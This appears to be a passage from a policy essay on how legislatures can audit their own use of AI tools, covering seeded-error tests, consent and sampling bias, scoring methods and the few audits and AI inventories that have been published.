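Much of the audit doesn't require members' queries. The auditor can run seeded-error tests and system tests on published bills, and can review most logs using only the time, the tool and the reviewer's decision. For confidential queries, a research service could have one of its own analysts trace the answers to their sources using the auditor's checklist. The auditor could repeat some of these checks if the members concerned consent, and publish only totals.

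Consent makes the sample less representative. Suppose 40 of 100 offices volunteer and 5% of their AI outputs contain errors. If the rate in the other 60 is 15% and every office produces the same number of outputs, the true rate is 11%:

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 15% = 11%.

The auditor should therefore say that the 5% applies to offices that volunteered. Accepting this limit is better than forcing members to hand over their queries, which would encourage them to switch to private accounts that no auditor can see.

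Keeping records for an audit creates a risk too, because an archive of every member's prompts would be valuable to a hacker or a foreign government. A legislature can delete the text of confidential prompts much sooner than its records of who approved each output, which it can keep for several years.

### The objection that audits reward paperwork

One objection to an audit is that it mainly shows how well an office produces documents. An office that writes a policy, fills in the IPU's questionnaires and trains its staff can look responsible even if its reviewers miss most errors. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* argues that for algorithmic audits to make anyone accountable, it must be clear who conducts them, what the auditors examine, and why and how they do it.

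The Norwegian scoring method shows how this can happen. Auditors rate each answer low, medium or high, worth 0, 0.5 or 1, and convert the total into a percentage. If a legislature scored high on nine questions and low on whether anyone monitors the output, it would get 90%, and a reader who saw only that figure wouldn't know that nobody checks the summaries. Riksrevisjonen recognises part of the problem, noting that a low or medium rating may be good enough for some systems. One participant in the IPU's webinar warned that maturity frameworks can become "rigid scoring exercises".

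The objection is strong against audits that only check rules, but weaker against audits that measure results. An office can write a policy quickly, but faking a 70% detection rate is harder if the auditor chooses the errors and the date. The first page of the audit report should give the error rate, the detection rate, and the numbers of untraceable outputs and unexplained security actions, with the policies in an annex.

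Staff can still manipulate audit results. A manager who learns the audit date in advance can put the best reviewers on duty, and a team that expects punishment may leave a chatbot it uses out of the inventory. It would help to treat the first audit as a baseline and not to discipline individuals for missing planted errors.

The audit also needs some paperwork, since nobody can reconcile 600 submissions without a list of them. For a small parliament, tracing 60 outputs might take 30 hours, and the inventory, a seeded-error test and a log review perhaps another 30. The total, about a week and a half of one person's time, is worth spending on a tool that informs votes but probably not on one that books meeting rooms.

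### What legislatures have published

Auditors have examined governments' use of AI much more than legislatures'. In March 2026, SAI Israel (2026) announced the final report of a joint audit in which 12 national audit offices examined how prepared their governments were for AI. The same month, GAO (2026) reported to two members of Congress on the US tax agency, which uses AI to answer taxpayers' questions and help choose which organisations to audit.

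Published audits of a legislature's own AI appear to be rare. In the United States, the closest is probably the Committee on House Administration's review of December 2024. The committee looked at four House and legislative offices in July 2023 and later added three. It checked whether each had assessed its AI governance, set up a staff working group, disclosed its uses of AI, run pilots and created an innovation lab. It concluded that all had made progress. This was essentially a rules audit by a committee that was also promoting AI, and it included no error rates. The committee left several questions for the next Congress, including how to measure the success of AI systems.

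Inventories of AI uses are easier to find. The Committee on House Administration's earlier reports link to one on the House Clerk's website. GAO, which belongs to the legislative branch, listed ten of its own AI uses in March 2026. Five were in operation, including a tool that finds and summarises laws requiring GAO to do an audit. GAO gives each tool's purpose, benefits, stage of development and techniques, but not its accuracy or the person responsible for it. Spain's Senate is preparing an inventory for its transparency website and a way for staff to report AI incidents.

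Evaluations of output are scarcer. FedScoop reported that the Congressional Research Service had disclosed that fewer than 3% of its AI bill summaries met its standards. That test measured the models' performance but not how well analysts would catch their mistakes. GAO plans to develop metrics for its AI work before it updates its strategy in 2027.

Some legislatures may have audited their AI without publishing the results. The Library of Congress' *Fiscal Year 2024* list of inspector general reports includes two from November 2023 marked "Not for Public Release", one on video surveillance and door-card data and one on the controls for a financial IT system. Legislatures can reasonably withhold details that would help an intruder, but it is much harder to justify withholding a sample size, an error rate or the share of planted errors that reviewers caught. Other legislatures could use those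 figures to judge their own.
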